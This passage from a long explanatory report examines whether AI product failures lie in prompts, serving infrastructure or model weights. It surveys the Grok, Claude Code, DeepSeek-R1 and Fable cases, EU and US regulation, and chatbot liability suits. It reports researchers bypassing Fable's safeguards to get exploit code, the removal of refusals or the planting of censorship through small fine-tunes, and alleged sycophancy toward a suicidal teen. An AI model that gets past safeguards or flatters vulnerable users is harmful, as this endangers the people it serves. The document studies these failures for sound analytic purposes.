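xAI looked for the responsible lines by ablation, removing parts of the text to see which ones mattered. It identified three. One described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human". xAI concluded that these lines had led the bot to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. It deleted the instructions, restructured the code and tested the bot on simulated versions of the threads. It wrote that no other service using a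 Grok model had been affected.

Several people disputed xAI's explanations. The historian Angus Johnston called them "easily falsified" (TechCrunch, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Beacken and Becker (2025) argue in *Chatbot Grok Doesn’t Glitch* that Grok drew its antisemitic tropes from training data, including material that circulates on X. The computer scientist Talia Ringer told the Associated Press that a fix would probably require retraining, and called filters and prompt edits "Band-Aids" (*Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*). xAI's later account contradicts Ringer's guess that the posts came from an early release of Grok 4.

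Another change to the wrapper might also explain the incident. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's public instructions to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. xAI later blamed only the code update of 7 July, but in its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025), it mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved". Axios also cites an observer who pointed out that Grok had already used one antisemitic catchphrase hundreds of times. If some of those posts came before the update, the update's unintended instructions, which were active for 16 hours, can't explain them.

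If xAI reported its ablations correctly, they show that the weights didn't produce such posts without those lines, but they don't rule out a contribution from the weights. The three lines don't mention Jews or Hitler, so that content must have come from the threads, other text in the prompt or the model's training. xAI could have tested for a contribution from the weights by giving the same lines and threads to an older Grok checkpoint or another company's model. If only the current Grok had praised Hitler, "independent of the underlying language model" would be wrong, even though deleting the lines stopped the posts.

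Outsiders couldn't run that test properly because the published prompts don't show what other text the code adds at run time. Members of Congress had to ask xAI about bias in its training data and about its tests before updates, in a letter that the Office of Senator Hickenlooper published as *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

The same month, xAI handled another fault differently. Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI edited the system prompt as a patch, writing in the prompt itself that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" (The Decoder, 2025).

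### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic documented a wrapper failure more fully after weeks of complaints that Claude Code, its programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, all of them outside the weights:

| Change | Symptom | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium | Users found the tool less intelligent | Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April |
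| On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug kept clearing it on every later turn | Claude became forgetful and repetitive | Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April |
| On 16 April, it added a word limit to the system prompt | Coding quality fell | Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April |

The API was unaffected, which pointed to the tool rather than the model. But the three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline. At first, Anthropic's staff couldn't reproduce the second fault, partly because an unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning hid the fault in most sessions.

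The word limit had passed several weeks of tests. Anthropic found the problem only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Since both models got worse under the same instruction, a fault in the new Opus 4.7 weights was unlikely to be the cause.

Users could check the first change by setting the effort back to high. They could also compare Claude Code with direct API calls, but from a difference they could have concluded only that something in the tool was wrong.

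### Routing and computation faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users complained about the answers Claude gave, both in the apps and through the API. Many suspected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the model. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problems to infrastructure bugs alone and says Anthropic never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

The first bug was in routing. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version that could handle much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing then sharply increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had problems throughout a conversation while others noticed nothing.

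It isn't clear whether this bug changed which weights users got. In *Anthropic full postmortem*, a commentary on the report, Kellogg (2025) presumed that the long-input servers ran a differently trained model, but Anthropic describes only a different server configuration. If Kellogg is right, the affected users got a different checkpoint, although the fault was still in the routing.

The other two bugs affected how the servers turned the model's output into text. One was a configuration error that occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The second was in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which under some conditions dropped the most probable one.

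Suppose the weights give "Paris" a probability of 97%, "the" 2% and "Lyon" 1%. If the software drops "Paris" and chooses between the other two in proportion to their probabilities, it picks "Lyon" a third of the time. The user sees a factual error, but further training would be the wrong fix because the model already gave the right answer the highest probability. Anthropic instead corrected the routing, reversed the faulty configuration and replaced the approximate calculation with an exact one.

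Anthropic's evaluations had missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use, because tests run elsewhere can't detect a routing error.

Customers could have gathered evidence of a serving fault by sending the same prompts to the same model through two sellers. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude, and neither of their platforms had the corrupted tokens or the faulty shortcut. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. But nobody outside Anthropic could confirm that it had found every cause, and Kellogg called the amount of detail "the minimum level of transparency".

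### DeepSeek-R1's two kinds of refusal

Outsiders had a much better chance of separating the layers with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, because anyone could download its weights. Fortune (2025) reported that when DeepSeek's app was asked about the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang, it displayed paragraphs about human rights violations, then replaced them with a stock message suggesting another subject. The model had written an answer, so something outside the model must have removed it.

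DeepSeek's API also had a filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 646 politically sensitive topics and found that the API sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

WIRED found censorship in both DeepSeek's app and the model itself after comparing the app, a copy of the model on another company's servers and a copy on its own computer (*Here’s How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works*, 2025). TechCrunch cited this finding in *No, DeepSeek isn’t uncensored if you run it locally* to correct the belief, held by many people, that running the model themselves would remove the censorship.

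When R1's weights are run elsewhere, the text no longer passes through DeepSeek's servers, so a refusal that persists must come from the weights, unless the new host has added a filter or instruction of its own. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) describe such refusals in *R1dacted*. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before answering, but on sensitive topics it left the reasoning section empty and either declined or, far more often, gave a standard statement favourable to the Chinese government. The researchers wrote 30 new questions for each of 96 categories, and R1 censored every answer in 66 of them.

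The test works only with R1's own weights. R1 is too large for an ordinary laptop, so many people ran one of six smaller "distilled" models, which DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. Naseh and colleagues gave these distilled models 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and the models censored at most 0.3% of them. Someone who ran a distilled model under the name "DeepSeek R1" could easily have concluded that all the censorship was in the app.

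DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that DeepSeek used in making R1, censored about 13% of the same prompts. This suggests that R1's later tuning added much of the behaviour, though the researchers had picked the prompts because R1 censored them, which exaggerates the difference. A small amount of tuning can be enough to produce censorship. When the researchers added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, the resulting model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan.

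Lin (2026) notes in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that independent groups have reduced R1's political refusals by changing its weights, for example by training it further on factual answers. Lin adds that with closed models, outsiders can't tell which behaviour comes from training and which from filtering.

### Changing one layer at a time

OpenAI's search for faults in Codex in October 2025 is a good example for an engineer facing vague complaints. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team moved all employees to the public setup, then tested hardware, versions of the program and recent prompt changes separately. The team also compared the exact tokens that different versions of the API had sent to the model. They found several small problems but no single large one.

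In one incident, a bug in token selection made answers switch language mid-sentence. A configuration error at Anthropic had earlier produced a very similar symptom, so an engineer can't identify the layer from the symptom alone.

The first step is to save some failing requests, with the date, settings and full text that the model received, and measure how often they fail. A rare fault can take many attempts to catch. In the worst hour of Anthropic's routing fault, when 16% of requests were misrouted, 18 independent attempts would have given a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. At the original rate of 0.8%, the same chance would have required 373 attempts. Each attempt should use a new session, because routing may send every message in a session to the same server.

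The engineer can then work inwards from the interface, restoring each layer before changing the next:

| Step | Change | Keep the same | Likely location if the fault disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start a new chat with memory and tools off | Model, system prompt, question | Earlier messages, stored notes or tool results |
| 2 | Switch off the filters in a test copy | Model and its full input | A filter |
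| 3 | Bypass the router and call the intended checkpoint | Input and settings | Routing |
| 4 | Remove the system prompt and any other text the code adds, then restore it line by line | Checkpoint, settings, servers | The line that brings the fault back, possibly together with the weights |
| 5 | Restore the old effort and sampling settings | Checkpoint and exact input tokens | A setting |
| 6 | Run the request on other hardware | Checkpoint, tokens, settings | Server, compiler or token-selection code |
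| 7 | Load the previous checkpoint | Tokens, settings, servers | Training between the two checkpoints |

A customer with only API access can do parts of this, such as changing the prompt or trying an older snapshot. Anyone can inspect a program whose code is public. In January 2026 the developer johnzfitch reported in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* a bug that had been in the Codex program since October and that OpenAI's investigation had missed.

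If the prompt and the weights changed at about the same time, the engineer should test all four combinations of old and new. If the fault appears only when the new prompt is used with the new weights, undoing either change will stop it. Once a repair seems to work, putting the suspected cause back should make the fault return. If it doesn't, something else may have caused the improvement.

If engineers edited the prompt as a stopgap for a fault in the weights, they should run the saved requests on the new checkpoint without the edit. Otherwise the edit could hide a fault that the new training didn't fix.

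## Which layer the statutes regulate

A legislature has to decide in advance which layer a legal duty applies to. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build around them. California and New York divide the layers differently. In June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic products offline with a letter about a "model", and lawyers then had trouble interpreting that word.

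### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The AI Act calls the kind of model inside a chat product a "general-purpose AI model". Article 3 defines this as an AI model that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different applications. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as text, predictions or decisions. According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. In these terms, GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose AI model and ChatGPT is an AI system.

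A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for purposes other than personal, non-professional ones. OpenAI is therefore the provider of both GPT-6 Astra and ChatGPT. If a startup builds a tutoring app on OpenAI's API, the startup is the app's provider and a school that uses it is a deployer, but a parent who tries it at home is neither.

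The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these terms. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The guidelines rely heavily on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions, such as a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations that can only transcribe speech. Above $10^{25}$ operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

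A company can place a model on the market through an API, as a download or inside a chatbot. If it puts its own model into its own app, it has the duties for both models and systems. The European Commission won't accept added safeguards as grounds for saying that a model poses no systemic risk, but they do count towards the provider's duty to manage that risk. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one set of weights, so if one is classed as posing systemic risk, the other is too, whatever classifiers Anthropic runs around it.

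Recital 97 is less helpful in borderline cases. It mentions an interface only as an example of a further component. Fable on the API has safety classifiers but no chat window, so it's debatable whether it is a model or a system.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pretraining run and to include all later development by the same provider or on its behalf. It doesn't count different stages of development as different models. Ai2's Olmo-3-1025-7B and the Think and Instruct checkpoints tuned from it would therefore apparently be one model in law, despite their very different test scores.

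The Commission chose this broad meaning because developers also compress models, merge their weights and distil them, which makes it hard to say where one model ends. A practical advantage is that a provider has to keep its documentation up to date across changes like the unnumbered updates to GPT-4o. But a researcher can't tell from the legal term "model" which checkpoint a safety test covered.

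A different rule applies when an outsider, called a downstream modifier, changes the model. The outsider becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of this, the Commission uses the compute spent on the modification:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

If the original training took $3\times10^{24}$ operations, the threshold is $10^{24}$. A company that fine-tunes the model with $10^{21}$ operations has used a thousandth of the threshold, so it doesn't become the model's provider. It may still be the provider of an AI system if it sells an app built on the fine-tuned model.

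The threshold changes if the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it. For a model without systemic risk, the European Commission then uses a third of $10^{23}$, or about $3.3\times10^{22}$. The fine-tune of $10^{21}$ is still below this, but one of $5\times10^{22}$ would be above it and would make the company a provider, which it wouldn't be if its supplier had disclosed the original compute. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold becomes a third of $10^{25}$.

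A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and data, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it may be unclear who the modifier is. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights, which would often be the original developer.

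One objection to the one-third line is that small tuning runs can change behaviour greatly. Naseh and colleagues made a model censor nearly all questions about Taiwan by adding 30 censored answers to 1,000 ordinary examples. Training compute is commonly estimated as six operations per parameter per token, so tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,030 examples of 500 tokens each would take about $2\times10^{16}$ operations. The one-third line for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model is about $8\times10^{22}$ operations, roughly four million times higher.

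Even tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant may not reach the one-third threshold. Ai2 spent about nine days tuning its larger Olmo 3 Think model, compared with 47 days on the earlier stages. Cluster time is only a rough guide to compute, but these figures suggest that an outsider could download the base model, repeat all of Ai2's tuning and stay well below the threshold.

The European Commission reasons that a modification that meets its threshold probably changes the model enough for regulators and customers to need new documentation, and probably uses enough data to raise copyright questions. It may also change the systemic risk in ways that the original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen. The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would be stricter for those modifying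 larger models. Its FAQ adds that most developers should be able to build on existing models without excessive regulation.

These are good reasons to put duties on someone who makes a very large change, but they don't show that smaller changes are harmless. The guidelines could still cover some smaller changes, because compute is only an indicator and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. The FAQ is stricter and describes the one-third threshold as if it were the test. The point about foreseeable risk also suggests that the Commission expects the original provider to plan for small modifications. If so, a company that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk should consider, before release, how little training it would take to remove the model's refusals.

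The one-third threshold dates from July 2025. The Commission expected few modifications to reach it at first, and said it might change its approach as technology and the market developed. The Act also lets the Commission adjust the $10^{25}$ threshold without new legislation, so a company relying on either figure needs to check the current text. The Commission's power to enforce these duties with fines began on 2 August 2026.

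### Frontier developers and chatbot operators

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, assigns duties to companies based on the models they train. *California SB 53* (2025), the text in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A "frontier developer" is someone who has trained such a model or started to, and a "large" one also has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates' revenue.

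All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Some of these duties therefore apply before there is any product.

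Unlike the Commission's guidelines, SB 53 requires a new report for "a substantially modified version" of a model, even when a developer modifies its own model. The law doesn't specify how much tuning makes a modification substantial, but each large developer has to explain in its plan how it decides.

An outsider who fine-tunes a frontier model probably doesn't become a frontier developer, because the definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" the necessary compute. This is less certain because the original training run also counts, so the outsider might have to add someone else's compute to its own. For a fine-tune of $10^{21}$ operations, counting only the outsider's own compute seems more natural.

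The word "deploy" can also confuse companies subject to both laws. In SB 53, it means making a frontier model available to others, so Anthropic deploys Fable. Under the EU law, Anthropic is Fable's provider, and a bank whose staff use Claude is the deployer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. The amended version uses California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, so descriptions of the law from 2025 may be wrong about which models it covers. The text on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)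 Act* page replaces the entire earlier article and shares a sentence with California's SB 53 about developers "taking due care". The amended law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York.

California's SB 243, also from 2025, regulates the chat product. It covers "companion chatbots". Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) describes these as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law's duties fall on the operator, which the text in AGORA's *California SB 243* (2025) defines as anyone who offers such a chatbot service to people in California. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that this includes a company offering a chatbot that someone else developed.

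An operator has to tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled. The operator also can't let the chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An operator could do much of this with a classifier and a banner, without changing the model's weights.

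As enacted, SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service, and some bots in video games and smart speakers, so it could cover a companion app but not an airline's help desk built on the same checkpoint. The table shows how each set of rules applies to a startup that rents a model through an API and sells a companion app in California and the EU.

| Rules | What they cover | Who has the duties | Does the startup have duties? |
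|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | General-purpose AI models on the EU market | The model's provider | No, unless it also modifies the model heavily |
| EU AI Act, rules for systems | AI systems, with duties that depend on their use | The system's provider and deployers | Yes, any that apply to this kind of system |
| SB 53 | Foundation models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | The frontier developer | No |
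| SB 243 | Companion chatbots available in California | The operator | Yes |

### The order that took Fable and Mythos offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department sent it a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, could access either one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both products for everyone.

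The letter's wording suggests that its target is the model. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the letter as requiring a licence for "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". Since the two products share their weights, the letter seems to list one model twice. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this would be the first time the department had treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The export regulations' definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, long before companies rented out language models.

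Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered three things the government might have meant to control: the model's weights, dangerous outputs such as instructions for a cyberattack, or any use of the running model. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when someone uses the API, so a control on the weights alone would have affected foreign employees with access to them but not ordinary users. Anthropic's description of the order as covering all foreign access fits a control on any use of the running model, and so does the order's result.

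The reported cause was in the wrapper. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit one. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and says all of them could produce the demonstration.

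Anthropic's repair was also in the wrapper. The company trained a new safety classifier, which it says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. It describes no change to Fable's weights.

The order in which access returned is harder to explain by a concern about the weights alone. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 stayed offline, though it had the same weights and more safeguards. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Mythos came back first because the government had approved its users, which makes sense only if the control depended on who would have access and what they could do with it.

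The order named the model, restricted the service, and responded to a weakness in the safeguards. The government hasn't explained which of these it meant to regulate. According to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. The letter cited laws on civilian technology that foreign military intelligence services could use.

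Whether the department could lawfully restrict the service depends on whether answering a prompt counts as exporting or "releasing" the model. According to Mayer Brown, the department took the position in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. A Fable user receives text but never sees the weights or source code, so Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release of the model's technology.

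The government could reasonably reply that someone can benefit from a model without obtaining its weights. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets a US model to write code for a missile guidance system. Competitors could also distil a model from its answers, as Anthropic itself has warned. But under export rules, giving a program's compiled code to a foreign national in the United States doesn't normally count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility that someone could laboriously copy a model from its answers therefore seems a weak reason to treat every answer as a release.

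An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department ended the order a week later, so the legal question may stay open until the government tries something similar again. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration completed a "voluntary framework" for "covered frontier models" in early August but declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework's definition of those models depends on the weights, the safeguards or the service.

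### Models, uses or companies

People who want to regulate models point out that dangerous abilities come from training. A few companies train the most capable models, and training them takes enormous amounts of computing, which a regulator can measure. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that, for a given type of model, training compute is strongly correlated with capability, and that a high compute threshold automatically exempts small developers. Caputo (2025) adds that governments can use compute to predict roughly what a new model will be able to do, and can keep the burden on large companies instead of users. Users are also unlikely to detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training.

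The argument is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download. Once the weights are public, the developer no longer controls the safeguards around them, so a regulator has to act before release.

Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that the safety of an output usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. The only harmful part of a phishing email may be a link, which the criminal can add afterwards. A model could avoid helping only by refusing to write ordinary emails, including marketing. Similarly, someone can ask a model for an accurate news summary and then publish it in a misleading context as disinformation. They therefore want most defences against misuse placed outside the model, for example in email scanners. They also suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

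Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they accept exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so training a model to refuse requests for them is useful. They also think it makes sense to study models directly when people rely on them for legal or medical advice.

Fable and Mythos support part of this argument. Code that exploits a vulnerability can help a defender test a repair or help a criminal break in, and the weights contain no information about which the user intends. Anthropic dealt with this by checking organisations before giving them Mythos, which supplies some of the missing context. But Narayanan and Kapoor also cited an assessment that open models added little risk in finding vulnerabilities, and that assessment no longer holds for the best models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than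 all but the most skilled human experts. If someone published weights like those, email scanners and rules for hosts would be a poor substitute for a decision made before release.

Cullen O'Keefe's more moderate reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, concludes that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, so a general rule against either is unhelpful. This fits the evidence better than the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, though their essay also allows for exceptions.

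One advantage of rules for products and uses is that they can address a particular harm. SB 243 concerns lonely or suicidal people talking to a chatbot, so legislators didn't need to predict everything a language model might do. The chatbot's operator can also see those conversations, while a developer that only rents out the model may not know that the app exists.

Broad rules about use are more troublesome, because a law meant to spare developers could burden a much larger number of ordinary companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI made a decision with a material effect on someone's access to jobs, loans or other services. A business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because the site's algorithm decides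 who sees the advertisement.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Their sample rule would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI models. They argue that a threshold based on training compute measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved mainly through reinforcement learning and by computing for longer when it answered. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly used less than $10^{26}$ operations, yet it outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming. A group of small models working together could also be more dangerous than one large model that the law covers.

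Training compute is also hard to count. A regulator has to decide whether to include the computing used to generate synthetic training data, or a failed run that the developer restarted. By 2025, observers thought post-training took 10 to 20% of a leading model's training compute, up from about 1%, and expected its share to grow. Caputo also worries that rules built around pretraining will stop working as developers rely less on pretraining.

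Some risks don't come from any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that lets a rival country steal a secret training method or fails to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Rules for the company could cover its security, its staff and all the models it uses together. Legislators can also follow spending more easily than changes in training methods.

SB 53 already combines model-based and company-based regulation. A model's compute determines who is a frontier developer, the company's revenue determines how much the law requires of it, and several duties concern the company's conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested such a combination, and it's a sensible compromise. The state also has to review the definitions every year. But the review only produces recommendations, whereas the EU can change its threshold directly, as the Center for Data Innovation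 points out. The California and EU definitions of an advanced model may therefore diverge further.

Rules that cover only large companies would miss some small ones that modify capable models. Suppose a five-person company downloads a very capable open-weight model, trains away its refusals and sells access through an API. Fine-tuning can cost as little as $200, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. The company would be far below the EU's one-third threshold, so the Commission would have to rely on the less definite test of whether the systemic risk had changed significantly. SB 53 probably wouldn't apply, SB 243 would apply only if the product was a companion chatbot, and a rule with a $1 billion spending threshold wouldn't cover the company. A rule about use could punish a customer who used the model in an attack, but only after the attack. The original developer could have tested before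 release how easily others could remove the refusals, and rules for models are best placed to require such tests.

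## Who is liable when a chat product causes harm

Laws like SB 53 and the AI Act impose duties before any harm occurs. Once a chat product has harmed someone, a court has to decide which company, if any, must pay. Most claims so far rest on product liability, the law that lets people injured by faulty goods seek compensation from the companies that made or sold them.

The manufacturer is the company that makes a product or, in some legal systems, puts its name on it. A component is a part of a finished product, such as a car's brakes. A design defect is a fault in the plan, so every copy has it, whereas a manufacturing defect is a fault in how a particular copy was made, such as a badly cast brake. California courts find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits.

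Under strict liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability normally covers products but not services, so AI companies have a strong reason to argue that a chatbot is a service.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that imitates fictional characters and other personalities. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

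The defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, but the court's 2025 order let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. The order is therefore not evidence that the app caused Sewell's death or that Google built any part of it.

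Florida's courts follow a legal text that doesn't define "product" and gives only physical examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. But a Florida court accepted that the ride-hailing company Lyft's app was a product in a case where one of its drivers hit someone. The injured person claimed the app had distracted the driver, so the alleged fault was unrelated to any idea the app expressed.

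The judge in *Garcia* used the same distinction. Garcia complained about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and about the app's design. She alleged that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters that behaved like people. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". The app could therefore count as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it.

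The distinction between an app's design and its words doesn't match the one between wrapper and model. A missing age check is a fault in the wrapper, but the human mannerisms come from both. The interface draws the three dots that imitate typing, while the model produces the "Uhm" and the insistence that it's a real person. The judge treated all of these as design, although some reach the user as words. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman calls the line illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. That objection is fair for claims about how characters talk but weaker for age checks, since a lawyer can prove that one is missing without quoting any replies.

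The defendants also argued that the US Constitution's free speech protection covers users' right to receive the chatbot's replies. The judge was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. Goldman considers the judge's position plainly wrong. If a higher court agreed with him, claims about what a model writes would become much harder to win, but some claims about the wrapper might survive.

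Garcia argued that Google was liable as the maker of a component, the language model. Under Florida law, a component's maker can be liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. The maker can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

Google denied making or distributing the app, and argued that Garcia hadn't shown that it contained any proprietary Google part. The founders had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, but the judge agreed that using similar technology alone wouldn't be enough, because Google had made that technology public. Garcia also alleged that the app's model was "invented and initially built at Google", and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. The judge found these allegations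 sufficient, and also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a defective product.

A trial would have had to separate the allegation about building the model from the one about renting out chips, because only the first could explain why the characters talked like people. The same chips would run a model that talked quite differently.

Goldman reads the order as suggesting that anyone who supplies a model for someone else's chatbot could be strictly liable for any resulting harm. The legal test is narrower, because it requires a defective component or substantial participation. Another court had found that a company that designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn did not substantially participate, and the judge contrasted Google's alleged role with that company's. But the order shows that a model's developer may have to go through expensive litigation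 before it can prove that it had little to do with the app.

Other courts can cite the order but don't have to follow it, and no higher court reviewed its reasoning. In July 2025 the judge refused to clear the way for an immediate appeal (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In January 2026 the parties, including Google and both founders, agreed to settle, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court filings didn't disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

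### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August (Raine and Raine, *Raine v. OpenAI*, 2025). OpenAI made both the model and the app, so the case involves no separate component maker. Distinguishing the layers still matters because proving each alleged defect requires different evidence.

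| Alleged defect | Where it would lie |
|---|---|
| The replies flattered and validated Adam, even in a crisis | Tuned model |
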